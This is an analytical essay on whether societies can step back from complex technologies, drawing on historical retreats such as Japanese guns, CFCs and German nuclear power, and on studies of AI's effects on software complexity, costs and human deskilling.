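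Specialists have rejected much of his account. Lords kept guns in their castles, and samurai went on studying gunnery. In *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009), the historian David Howell describes how villagers used their many guns to keep wild boar and deer off their crops. The Tokugawa had also ended more than a century of civil war, so armies stopped using guns mainly because they had stopped fighting. Japan kept its guns, though it stopped fighting battles with them and mostly stopped trying to improve them.

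Japan's partial retreat from guns lasted as long as no rival could exploit it. By 1615 the Tokugawa had defeated their last serious challenger at home, and the sea and strict controls on foreign contact kept others away. That safety ended when American warships arrived in 1853. Japanese governments and lords hurried to buy modern weapons, and both sides used them in the civil war of 1868–69. Because people were still familiar with guns, they could reverse the retreat quickly. While it lasted, gunsmiths lost orders, and peasants had already lost many of their weapons in the confiscations that began in 1588. The retreat probably did not make Japan simpler, because the government needed licences, registers and inspections to control the remaining guns.

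### Ozone-depleting chemicals

The phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, is a clearer example of an industry giving up a technology. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and as solvents. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light, and in 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required them to halve their use of the main CFCs. They soon agreed on a full phase-out, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in poorer ones. They have since eliminated about 99 percent of the chemicals the treaty controls, and according to a 2022 United Nations assessment, ozone over Antarctica should return to its 1980 level around 2066.

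People kept their refrigerators, and manufacturers replaced CFCs with related chemicals that do less harm to ozone or none. Some of these turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 governments agreed to cut those as well. Most uses of CFCs continued with substitutes, but some disappeared. Electronics firms had washed circuit boards in a CFC solvent to remove residue left by soldering. Many found that they could skip the washing if they used a different soldering flux that left little residue.

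Firms that stayed with CFCs while their competitors paid for alternatives might have gained an advantage. The treaty reduced that risk by restricting trade with countries that did not join, and a fund financed by richer countries helped poorer ones pay for the change. Large producers such as DuPont could also sell the substitutes. Cheating still happened, and in 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, after which emissions fell. The world got rid of a dangerous technology by becoming more complex in Tainter's sense, adding a treaty, a fund, trade controls and a monitoring network.

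### Nuclear power in Germany

In 2010 Germany's 17 nuclear reactors produced about 22 percent of its electricity. A centre-left government had passed a law in 2002 to phase them out, but in 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended their lives by an average of 12 years. After the accident at Fukushima in Japan in March 2011, her government reversed course, closed eight reactors that year and set a deadline of 2022 for the rest. During the gas crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Germany let the last three run a few months longer, until 15 April 2023.

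Germans replaced the reactors' power rather than doing without it. By 2023 renewable sources supplied about half of the electricity they used. Coal's share had fallen too, though it would probably have fallen faster if the reactors had kept running. In a 2019 working paper, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the phase-out cost about $12 billion a year, mostly from roughly 1,100 additional deaths a year due to air pollution. Supporters of the phase-out could reply that it helped win votes for wind and solar power, and that Germany would have built fewer turbines if it had kept its reactors. The phase-out also cost taxpayers about €2.4 billion, which the government agreed in 2021 to pay energy companies in compensation.

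Germany could give up nuclear power because its neighbours sell it electricity through a shared grid when it runs short, and because having fewer reactors did not make it vulnerable to conquest. Energy-intensive firms abroad may have gained from higher German energy prices, though it is hard to separate the effect of the nuclear exit from that of expensive gas.

The exit has also become hard to undo because operators have been dismantling the plants. In October 2025, demolition crews blew up the two cooling towers at Gundremmingen in Bavaria. Stepping back from a technology can therefore be hard to reverse, too. Seventeen large reactors have given way to tens of thousands of wind turbines and millions of solar installations, whose output grid operators have to balance from minute to minute. Some of that change would have happened anyway, but giving up a complicated technology doesn't necessarily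 make a society simpler.

### Printed schoolbooks in Sweden

Swedish schools adopted laptops and tablets early, and in many classrooms these replaced printed textbooks. In 2023 the government dropped a proposed digital strategy for schools, set aside 685 million kronor for books that year, and promised about 500 million for each of the next two years. The 2023 funding comes to roughly 600 kronor, or about €55, for each of the roughly 1.1 million pupils in compulsory school. Since July 2024 the law has entitled pupils to textbooks. The government has also removed the requirement for preschools to use digital tools, and in 2025 announced a ban on mobile phones during the school day from autumn 2026.

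Swedish ministers pointed to falling reading scores. Sweden's average in an international test of ten-year-olds fell from 555 in 2016 to 544 in 2021. This drop is poor evidence against screens, because the pandemic came in between and scores fell in many other countries too. The policy may still be sensible, but nobody yet knows whether it has helped pupils read better.

Sweden's retreat is also only partial. Older pupils still use computers, so many schools now have to maintain two sets of materials, which is more complex than maintaining one. The change was cheap because publishers still printed textbooks and many teachers had learned to teach from them. If Sweden had waited until those teachers retired, it would have had to train their replacements as well as buy the books.

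### The case for simplifying by choice

None of these examples would satisfy Samuel Alexander, an Australian researcher who wants industrial societies to deliberately and permanently use less energy and fewer resources. In *Resilience through simplification* (2012), he accepts most of Tainter's theory but rejects Tainter's pessimism about such a policy. Alexander quotes Tainter's argument that a society trying to consume less over the long term would have to be "uniquely lucky in not encountering problems" or leave its problems unsolved.

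Alexander replies that Tainter treats problems as if they came from outside society. A state that fears its neighbour could raise an army, build a wall, negotiate a treaty or increase trade, and these cost very different amounts. People may also disagree about whether something is a problem, and about whose problems deserve money. If they change their values, some expensive problems may disappear. The circuit board case supports his argument, because engineers had spent years looking for a better way to clean boards when many didn't need cleaning.

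His own examples are less helpful. He cites military spending and advertising as areas where rivals cancel out each other's efforts, so everyone could spend less and lose nothing. That is true if they all cut together, but a country that decides by itself that security is no longer a problem may still be threatened by its neighbour. Tainter thinks states are stuck in this situation. Getting rivals to cut together takes an enforced agreement, as with CFCs, and not just a change of values.

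Tainter also doubts that people will give up things they want and can afford because of "abstract projections about the future". Alexander answers that many consumers in rich countries would be happier with fewer possessions and more free time. If so, the policy would not require much sacrifice, but we would need to explain why these consumers haven't already chosen to live that way. The likely reasons, such as habit or a neighbourhood built for cars, are obstacles that a change of outlook won't remove.

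Tainter and Alexander agree about Byzantium more than Alexander's tone suggests. Tainter calls it the only large, complex society to have systematically simplified, and says the simplification was forced and temporary. Alexander therefore doesn't claim it as a precedent, so he has no historical example of what he recommends. He expects that governments will never start to simplify, because they depend on taxes from a growing economy, and he puts his hopes in grassroots movements such as eco-villages and transition towns, where residents try to rely less on oil. Yet governments led or negotiated every retreat described above. Their dependence on taxes is a good reason to doubt that they would shrink a whole economy, but it is a much weaker argument against their dropping a single technology.

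Alexander also assumes that using less energy generally means less complexity. It often does, but an eco-village with solar panels, a shared workshop and rotas may use little energy and still have many rules. Its residents probably still go to the city's hospital when they are ill. Alexander also argued that change was urgent partly because oil production had reached a plateau and would soon decline, but the world has since produced more oil than it did in 2012.

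### What the successful cases share

| Case | Reduction or substitution | Who bore much of the cost | Could rivals exploit it? | Later reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byzantine army and administration | Partly a net reduction | Soldiers, Anatolian villagers | Yes, but not decisively | Gradual, over centuries |
| Guns in Japan | Less military use | Gunsmiths, disarmed peasants | Not until 1853 | Yes, within about 15 years |
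| CFCs | Mostly substitution | Producers, consumers, richer governments | The treaty limited it | No, despite some cheating |
| German nuclear power | Substitution | Taxpayers, electricity users, people breathing coal smoke | Only commercially | No |
| Swedish schoolbooks | Partial substitution | Taxpayers | Hardly | Not so far |

In each case people had another way to do the essential work. Byzantine soldiers could farm, Japanese lords had swords and no wars to fight, and chemical firms could make substitutes. Tainter (2014) argues in *Complexity, problem-solving, sustainability and resilience* that resilient societies need problem-solving capacity in reserve, and a usable alternative is one form of that capacity. The Byzantine government was short of money, but by Tainter's account it still had land to give its soldiers.

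In these cases, rivals were absent, bound by an agreement, or unable to gain a decisive advantage from the retreat. Decision-makers could also compensate those who stood to lose or overrule them. Germany paid its energy companies and the Montreal Protocol's fund paid poorer countries, while the Tokugawa took weapons from peasants. Most of the retreats followed a shock or visible harm, which fits Tainter's view that people rarely simplify while they can comfortably carry on.

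These conditions come from five cases chosen because they were already known as retreats. Failed attempts are not included, so the cases can't show how often stepping back works, and some failures may have had the same conditions. Four of the five cases concern a single technology in a society that otherwise stayed as complex as before or became more so. Only Byzantium simplified much of a state, and only after losing most of its territory. In all five cases, some people still knew the alternative.

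## Whether AI lowers or raises the cost of complexity

How hard it would be to step back from AI depends partly on whether AI makes complicated arrangements cheaper or more expensive to run. If it mostly adds work and expense, an institution that gives it up loses little. But if it makes these arrangements cheaper, people will probably build more of them, and an institution that later gives up AI will still have to maintain them all.

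### A costly layer or a cheaper kind of complexity

On one reading, AI is another costly layer of complexity. Girard and colleagues argue that computing and social complexity feed each other, because complicated economies need computers to coordinate them and computers allow economies to become more complicated still. Computers also depend on a long supply chain. Girard and colleagues report that digital devices contain up to 50 chemical elements, and that the machines that can etch the most advanced smartphone chips cost several hundred million dollars each and are made by only one company, ASML in the Netherlands. Schön and colleagues note that Google's emissions were 51 percent higher in 2024 than in 2019, although the company had improved its efficiency and bought more renewable power. In the hospital, an AI that checks prescriptions would join the second signature, the ward pharmacist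 and the committee, and somebody would have to audit the AI as well.

On the other reading, AI is one of the rare changes that make complexity cheaper to run. Tainter counts the agricultural, industrial and information revolutions among these changes, which he says may involve "new types of complexity that lower costs". James Watt's steam engine pumped water out of coal mines, which made coal cheaper. More people could then afford steam engines, which lowered the price of coal further. Tainter's more recent example is the United States military, which has come to rely on sensors, satellites and software since the 1970s. He calls it vastly more complex than before, but says this saves money because forces that can pinpoint a target waste less ammunition and need fewer weapons and people. He gives no figures for the savings or for the cost of the new systems. He was writing in 2006, so the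 idea that AI continues the information revolution he had in mind is an inference.

AI can add some costs and reduce others. Steam engines were expensive to build and run, but they made coal cheaper. AI lowers the overall cost of complexity only if it saves more elsewhere than it costs.

### The worked example with AI

In the earlier example, complexity C brought a yearly benefit of 20 times the square root of C and cost 2 per unit to maintain, so the best level was 25. Suppose AI halves the unit cost to 1, including the cost of the AI. The best level then rises to 100, because each unit added up to that point brings more benefit than it costs.

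| Situation | Complexity (C) | Yearly benefit | Yearly cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 25 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| AI arrives, complexity stays the same | 25 | 100 | 25 | 75 |
| Complexity grows to the new best level | 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| The society withdraws the AI | 100 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| The society has simplified | 25 | 100 | 50 | 50 |

AI doubles the society's net benefit, but withdrawing it leaves the society with nothing to spare, which is worse than before it had AI. This can happen without anyone making a mistake or the AI misbehaving. Officials were right to expand the administration, because each addition brought in more than it took to maintain at the time. The withdrawal may be right too, if someone has found a dangerous flaw or a war has cut off the supply of chips. The society is in trouble only because it has four times as much complexity as before,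 and each unit again takes as much to maintain as it did before AI.

Half of the gain from AI came from running the existing administration more cheaply. The other half, 25 a year, came from expanding the administration from 25 to 100, and that expansion created all of the risk. A society that stopped at 49 would net 91 a year with AI and 42 without it, so it would give up 9 a year to avoid most of the fall. Few societies would stop there, because the next small addition would still increase the net gain.

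Losing AI is also more dangerous the more it has cut the cost of complexity. If AI cut the unit cost by only a quarter, to 1.5, the best level of complexity would be about 44, and losing AI would leave a net benefit of 44, not far below the original 50. If it cut the unit cost to 0.8, losing AI would leave the society with a net loss of more than 60 a year.

Adopting AI can still be a good decision. Suppose that after the withdrawal the society takes ten years to shrink from 100 to 25 in equal steps. Over those years it falls short of its old net benefit by a total of about 220. AI had been earning it an extra 50 a year, so it would still be ahead if it had used AI at that level for more than about four and a half years. It would need to have saved some of the money, though, because a society with a net benefit of 0 can't pay for a war or a bad harvest.

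The same example can illustrate the costly-layer reading. Suppose AI halves the unit cost to 1 but costs 30 a year, however much the society uses it. At C = 25 it saves only 25, so it isn't worth having. At C = 100 the society nets 70 with AI, more than the original 50. AI of this kind is worth having only if the society becomes more complex, so those who have already bought it have a strong reason to expand.

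The example assumes that complexity grows when its unit cost falls, and that it shrinks slowly afterwards. It also assumes that the old unit cost of 2 comes back unchanged, which would be optimistic if people had forgotten how to work without AI. Tainter would object to the idea of a best level, because he writes that industrial societies keep generating more complexity and so have no optimum. That is a fair criticism of the number 100, which would change with every new problem. But the argument holds even if the society doesn't settle at 100, because at any level above 25, losing the AI leaves it worse off than it was before.

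### Whether cheaper code leads to more complexity

Software offers the best test so far, because programmers took up AI early and keep records of nearly every change they make. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, and compared what the two did afterwards. The tools were autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that work through a task alone. The table gives the estimated effect of adopting all three.

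| What the developer produced | Multiple of the expected amount |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues found that coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180 percent, while releases rose by only 30 percent. They attribute the difference to the work people still do between writing code and publishing it, such as reviewing changes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that neither replaces the other well. In a simplified example with that elasticity, where output depends equally on AI-written code and human effort, doubling the code while human effort stays fixed raises output by about 21 percent. An unlimited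 supply of code raises it by only 26 percent.

The benefit to users may be smaller still. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large software marketplaces. New apps have multiplied since mid-2025 on the Apple App Store and the Chrome Web Store, with a milder rise on Google Play and little change on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not rise on any of the four, and a growing share of new apps had hardly any users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find the good ones.

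In the worked example, 2.8 times as much complexity would bring 1.67 times the benefit. If commits stood for complexity and releases for benefit, the real return would be well below that. But both are only rough measures. Developers throw away some of what they write, so more commits don't necessarily mean a larger system. The study also leaves out software that companies and governments write for their own use, the kind a hospital or tax office would depend on.

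Another study finds a much smaller effect, even at the coding stage. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions in more than 30 million commits. In the data release for *Who is using AI to code?*, they estimate that AI writes about 29 percent of Python functions in the United States, but that this has raised code contributions by only 3.6 percent. The results probably differ partly because the studies measured different groups, since the 180 percent applies to developers who had adopted all three kinds of tool.

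*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring the complexity that remains. It followed 802 of the developers at a mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. He and colleagues compared developers with colleagues in the same month and attributed a rise of about 1.46 times to AI. They regard even this as an upper bound for the industry, because the company was keen on AI and set no limit on spending.

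Between 2024 and 2026, the company's code grew from about 4 million lines to 6.5 million, and its repositories, the separate stores in which it keeps its projects, grew from about 500 to more than 1,000. Some of that growth would have happened without AI, and some came before most developers used the tools. Still, the company has far more software to maintain, as the worked example would suggest, although the growth is well short of fourfold.

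The company's code review has also changed. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39 to 21 percent. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Developers did not reverse their changes more often, so He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality, though they could not measure a slower decline. If the company gave up its AI tools, it would add new code more slowly, but its engineers would still have to maintain 6.5 million lines, including many that none of them had examined closely.

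The other assumption, that complexity shrinks slowly, is harder to test because no company in these studies has tried to reduce it. A firm can delete an unused program in an afternoon, but it will take much longer to withdraw one that customers have built into their own work.

### Electricity and the price of a task

The AI layer has become large, judging by its energy use. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that data centres used 17 percent more electricity in 2025 than the year before. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects their consumption to double to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, with sites designed for AI accounting for about three-quarters of the increase. TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030*, which draws on the same forecasts, reports that the capacity of 93 large AI sites grew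 from under 2 gigawatts to about 17 in two years, and that the sites could need as much power as Great Britain when complete.

These totals can't show which reading is right. In Tainter's own example of a change that lowered costs, cheaper coal led people to burn more of it, which raised total energy use. Electricity use would rise if AI were wasteful, but also if it were so productive that everybody wanted more of it. To tell which reading is right, one would need to compare how much energy and labour people use to get the same result with and without AI.

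AI providers charge by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used 21,024 posted prices and benchmark scores to estimate that the price per token, at a constant level of quality, fell by about 40 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026. The margin of error runs from about 10 to 59 percent a year. Nearly all of the fall came from better models being released at similar prices, and the quality-adjusted price did not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

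A hospital or a software firm pays for completed tasks, though, and the price of a task can rise even when the price per token falls. If a new model charges 40 percent less per token but uses three times as many tokens, the task costs 80 percent more. Zhu could not establish whether the price per completed task rose or fell, partly because the token counts all came from one measurement in the summer of 2026. Zhu also cites a much more favourable estimate, by Emberson and Roodman of the research group Epoch AI, that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. They followed the cheapest way to reach each level. Zhu's task figures cover only 14 of the 87 models on this frontier of cheapest options, so they neither confirm nor contradict the estimate.

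Buyers often don't choose the cheapest option. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending per developer on one AI tool, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. Spending per pull request therefore rose from less than $2 to roughly $19. An engineer's salary is many times the tool's cost, so the company may still have saved money. But falling token prices did not shrink its AI bill, because its developers used so many more tokens.

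Even free AI might not halve the cost of complexity if people still have to do some of the work. Suppose 1.2 of the original unit cost of 2 goes to work that needs a person, like the review that held up releases in Demirer and colleagues' study. The unit cost then can't fall below 1.2, and the best level of complexity can't rise above about 69. Withdrawing AI at that level would leave a net benefit of about 28, a serious loss but much milder than a fall to 0.

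### AI as a tool for simplifying

People can also use AI to get rid of complexity. Much of the cost of retiring an old computer system is the cost of finding out what it does, since the people who wrote it have often left and the documentation is missing or wrong. An AI that can read the code, explain it and write tests for a replacement makes that job cheaper. The possible savings are large, because for years the United States government has spent about 80 percent of its information technology budget on running and maintaining existing systems. In 2024 its defence research agency, DARPA, started a programme to automate the translation of old code from the language C into Rust, which prevents many common security flaws. In July 2026 Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript, used AI to port it. Teams often put off this kind of rewriting because it takes so long.

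Translating a program doesn't necessarily simplify anything. If a benefits agency moves its software into a modern language but keeps every rule and exception, claimants and staff face the same system as before. The agency may find it easier to drop rules later, because its programmers can now see which code depends on them. But some of the complexity may only have moved to the AI that the agency now needs to maintain the new code.

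Cheaper rewriting could still lead a society to simplify. In the earlier example, the society stayed at C = 64 because its government valued the savings from simplifying at 72, less than the exit cost of 100. If AI cut the exit cost to 60, the same government would simplify.

However, AI may remove the reason to simplify even as it makes simplifying easier. If it also halves the unit cost of complexity, the society at 64 nets 96, and cutting back to 25 would reduce that to 75. An official who wanted to close an unnecessary department would be told, correctly, that AI had made it affordable.

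It also matters whether the society simplifies before or after it loses its AI. If the society at 100 loses its AI suddenly, it has to simplify without it, at the old cost and with a net benefit of 0. If it has warning, it can use the AI to simplify first. Its net benefit then falls from 100 to 75 as it shrinks, and to 50 when it gives up the AI, but never drops below where it began (leaving aside the exit cost). A planned withdrawal could therefore be far less painful than an abrupt one, provided the reason for withdrawing the AI allows time to keep using it.

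So far there is more evidence that AI helps people build than that it helps them simplify. At He and colleagues' company, adopting AI raised developers' output by about 44 percent in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12 percent in older ones, an effect too small to distinguish from chance. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not explain the difference. Pull requests for maintenance, which includes cleaning up code, grew no faster than pull requests in general, while those for new features and bug fixes grew faster. He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes corrected old faults or new ones in AI-written code.

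### What would show which effect is larger

A good study of whether AI lowers or raises the cost of complexity would follow several institutions for some years. It would track how much each spends to provide the same service, including the cost of AI and human checking, and how many systems, rules and specialised roles it uses. Counting lines of code or pull requests wouldn't be enough, because those counts measure activity rather than what an institution has to keep running.

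| Cost of the same service | Systems, rules and roles in use | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rise | AI is mainly a further costly layer |
| Falls | Rise | AI makes complexity cheaper, and institutions add more of it |
| Falls | Fall | AI mainly helps people to simplify |

The software company clearly has more systems than before, so it doesn't fit the last row for now. It could fit either of the other two rows, because nobody has published what the company spends to give its customers the same service.

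AI outages could also be a test. If a tax office loses its AI for a week and clears as many returns as it did before it had any, it has not grown beyond what its staff can manage. If it clears far fewer, either it is above 25 in the worked example or its staff are out of practice, and researchers would need to examine the staff and the systems separately to find out which.

Managers' choices may matter as much as the technology. The software company asked its engineers for more merged pull requests, and both the number of merged requests and the codebase grew. Another company could test how much of the growth comes from AI and how much from what managers ask for. It would give all its teams the same AI tools, but reward half of them for new features and the other half for safely retiring old systems.

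## Whether people keep the skill to work without AI

The worked example assumed that people who give up AI can work as well as they did before they had it. If they had lost enough skill to raise the unit cost from 2 to 2.4, the society at C = 100 would lose 40 a year after the withdrawal instead of breaking even. After shrinking back to 25, it would net 40 a year where it once netted 50.

An institution can lose a skill because its experienced staff get worse at the work, or because new staff never learn it. In the hospital that gave its drug checks to AI, a pharmacist who trained before the change may be rusty, while one who trained after it may never have checked a prescription unaided. Researchers have looked for declining skill mainly in doctors and pilots, and for failure to learn mainly in students and programmers.

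### Experienced doctors and pilots

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four clinics in Poland began to use an AI that marks possible growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies the same doctors did without AI in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before the AI arrived and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients afterwards. The 19 doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

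The fall of 6 percentage points has a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, and Budzyń and colleagues still found a fall after adjusting for the patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas (the ones most likely to become cancer) per patient hardly changed, but these are rare, so the study could easily have missed a difference.

The clinics also got busier after Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed them to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, 74 percent more than in the first. The doctors may have been hurrying, and there is no record of how long they spent looking. The patients may also have differed in ways that age and sex don't capture. Even with the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients, fewer than they had found without it a few months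 earlier. In trials, AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points. If it helped as much in these clinics, lost skill alone would not easily explain the lower rate. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone was responsible. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a different colonoscopy study, by Okumura and co-authors, calls that study's results "a reassuring signal".

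If AI did cause the fall, lack of practice is an unlikely reason. The clinics switched the AI on or off according to the date, so the doctors still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without it, only 18 percent fewer than before. More plausibly, they had got used to waiting for the AI's marks and searched less carefully when none appeared. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused without it. A habit like that might fade after a few weeks without AI, and then it would do little to stop clinics from giving up AI. Nobody knows whether it would fade, because the study did not follow the doctors after a lasting withdrawal.

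People in aviation have had the same worry for much longer. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner, Jonathan Schooler and two co-authors tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could mostly still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation normally did for them, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. The study was small and had no comparison group of pilots who had always flown manually, so it can't show how much skill the pilots had lost. But it suggests that some skills survive disuse much better than others.

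### People who are still learning

The best-known trial on learning took place in a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, divided nearly 1,000 students into three groups for maths practice. One group had only textbooks and notes, another had an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4, and the third had GPT Tutor, a version that drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers (Knowledge at Wharton, *Without guardrails, generative AI can harm education*). The four 90-minute sessions covered about 15 percent of the term's material (PsyPost, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*).

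The ordinary version raised students' scores during practice by 48 percent, and GPT Tutor raised them by 127 percent. When the students then took an exam without AI, those who had used the ordinary version scored 17 percent lower than those who had never had AI. Students who had used GPT Tutor largely avoided this harm. Bastani and colleagues think students had used the ordinary version as a "crutch", asking it for solutions they should have been working out.

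The students were learning the material for the first time, so they had missed some of the practice that builds the skill rather than lost a skill they already had. The trial also shows that whether students miss this practice depends on what the AI does. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a 2024 experiment with 274 people, found learning gains of 17 percent with hints written by ChatGPT and under 2 percent with no help. A society could therefore use AI in its schools and still end up with more people who can work without it, if students mostly get hints.

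*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials with 1,222 people in all. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems, some of them with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and then did three more without it. The group that had started with AI solved 57 percent of the last three problems, compared with 74 percent for the other group, and skipped 20 percent, compared with 11 percent. But the comparison was biased against AI, because it left out anyone who had solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, and people with AI could pass that test by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 26 percent of the people without AI and only 3 percent of those with it, so more weak solvers probably stayed in the AI group.

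The second trial corrected this by first testing everyone on easy fractions without AI. The gap shrank to 6 percentage points (71 percent versus 77 percent), and the difference in skipped problems was small enough to be due to chance.

| How people in the second trial used AI, by their own account | Share of AI group | Problems solved afterwards without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 61% | 65% |
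| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% |
| Comparison group, who had no AI | – | 77% |

This looks like the Turkish result, with the harm concentrated among people who asked for answers. But people chose how to use the AI, so the groups may have differed from the start. Those who ignored it had no more help than the comparison group and still did much better, which suggests they were more able or more determined, although the easy test had not shown a difference.

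The sessions also lasted only about 15 minutes, and nobody was paid for correct answers. Adults don't forget fractions that quickly, but they may have missed some practice on the harder problems or become less patient. Neither is strong evidence about how a pharmacist would do when patients depend on the answer.

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles without AI, then with simulated AI help available on request, then without it again. They asked for help more often when it cost less, and those who asked did worse in the final round. Weaker solvers probably asked more, so the help may not have caused all of the difference. If the help caused some of it, cheaper AI would mean less learning even if the AI itself stayed the same.

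Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Codeforces does not enforce any ban on AI, and Yao points out that a programmer who uses AI to learn faster can produce the same work there as one who uses it to avoid practising. Yao therefore checked which users reached two international contests that are held in person and forbid AI. The results fit the idea that these contests select people who kept practising over those who relied on AI instead, but they don't prove it, because contestants may also differ from other users in talent and ambition.

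*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes the same problem on a larger scale. Records of how people use AI at work cover many people but show only how they apply skills they already have, while experiments can measure learning but only in small groups. The paper therefore does not claim that current evidence proves AI is eroding learning at scale. A firm could produce good work for years while its new staff learned little, and find out only when the older staff left.

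### A model in which skill collapses

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, try to work out where this could lead. Their model follows two quantities that run from 0 to 1. H is how skilled people are, and D is the share of their tasks that they delegate to AI. K is how capable the AI is, on the same scale as H. In each step of time:

- change in skill = α × (H + 0.01) × (1 − H) × (1 − D) − β × H × D
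- change in delegation = γ × (K − H) × D × (1 − D) + δ × D × (1 − D) × average D

In the skill equation, people learn only from tasks they do themselves, and they learn fastest at an intermediate skill level. They forget more as they delegate a larger share of their tasks. In the delegation equation, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when other people are delegating.

With the main settings that Park and colleagues use (α = 0.05 and β = 0.03), someone with a skill of 0.8 who delegates a tenth of the work gains 0.0073 per step from practice and loses 0.0024 to forgetting. If they delegate half, they gain 0.0041 and lose 0.0120. At that level of skill, they lose more than they gain once they delegate more than about a quarter of the work.

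The model has two self-sustaining states. In one, people are fully skilled and delegate nothing, because the AI is worse than they are. In the other, they delegate everything, so they never practise, have no skill, and have no reason to stop delegating. As long as K is below 1, a society can settle in either state, depending on where it starts.

Park and colleagues simulated 100 people for 200 steps to see how a better AI affects this. The simulation included some random variation, and the AI was unavailable in 5 percent of steps.

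| AI capability (K) | Average skill at the end |
|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.594 |
| 0.90 | 0.162 |
| 0.95 | 0.045 |

Skill falls most steeply around K = 0.85, which the paper calls the critical threshold. The effect is named after an ecological result in which giving a species more food can destabilise the whole system.

### How far to trust the threshold

The 0.85 threshold comes from the simulation. In the equations alone, the fully skilled state remains stable until K reaches 1. Park and colleagues attribute the difference to random variation, which pushes some people over the boundary early. The threshold also depends on people's initial skill and how much they already delegate, not only on the AI. The simulated people begin with a skill of about 0.8 and delegate about a tenth of their work. With the main settings, people cut back on AI only if their skill exceeds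 the AI's by more than the average share of work delegated, so delegation grows at first with any AI better than 0.7. When the equations start from a skill of 0.95 and almost no delegation, people stay close to full skill for any K below 1.

Park and colleagues conclude that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. This estimate depends on a constant in the skill equation, which they set to 0.01 to represent people's ability to relearn from almost nothing. If it were 0, people with no skill could never start relearning. At 0.01, they start at a hundredth of the basic learning rate α. But they learn faster as their skill returns, and solving the equation gives a much shorter recovery time.

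| Change in skill | Steps needed |
|---|---|
| From 0.9 down to 0.01, delegating everything | 150 |
| From 0.01 back up to 0.9, delegating nothing | 121 |

By the paper's equation, then, recovery takes slightly less time than decline. The supplement gives about 2,000 steps for going from no skill to half, but the main text gives a recovery time of 78. The equation gives 92, which is less than two years if a step is a week and almost eight if it is a month.

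In this model, getting people to stop delegating to AI is much harder than getting them to relearn the skill afterwards. People with little skill always prefer an AI that is better than they are, so they never start practising while it is available. If a society took the AI away, people would regain the skill at a moderate pace, but they would have to manage without it in the meantime.

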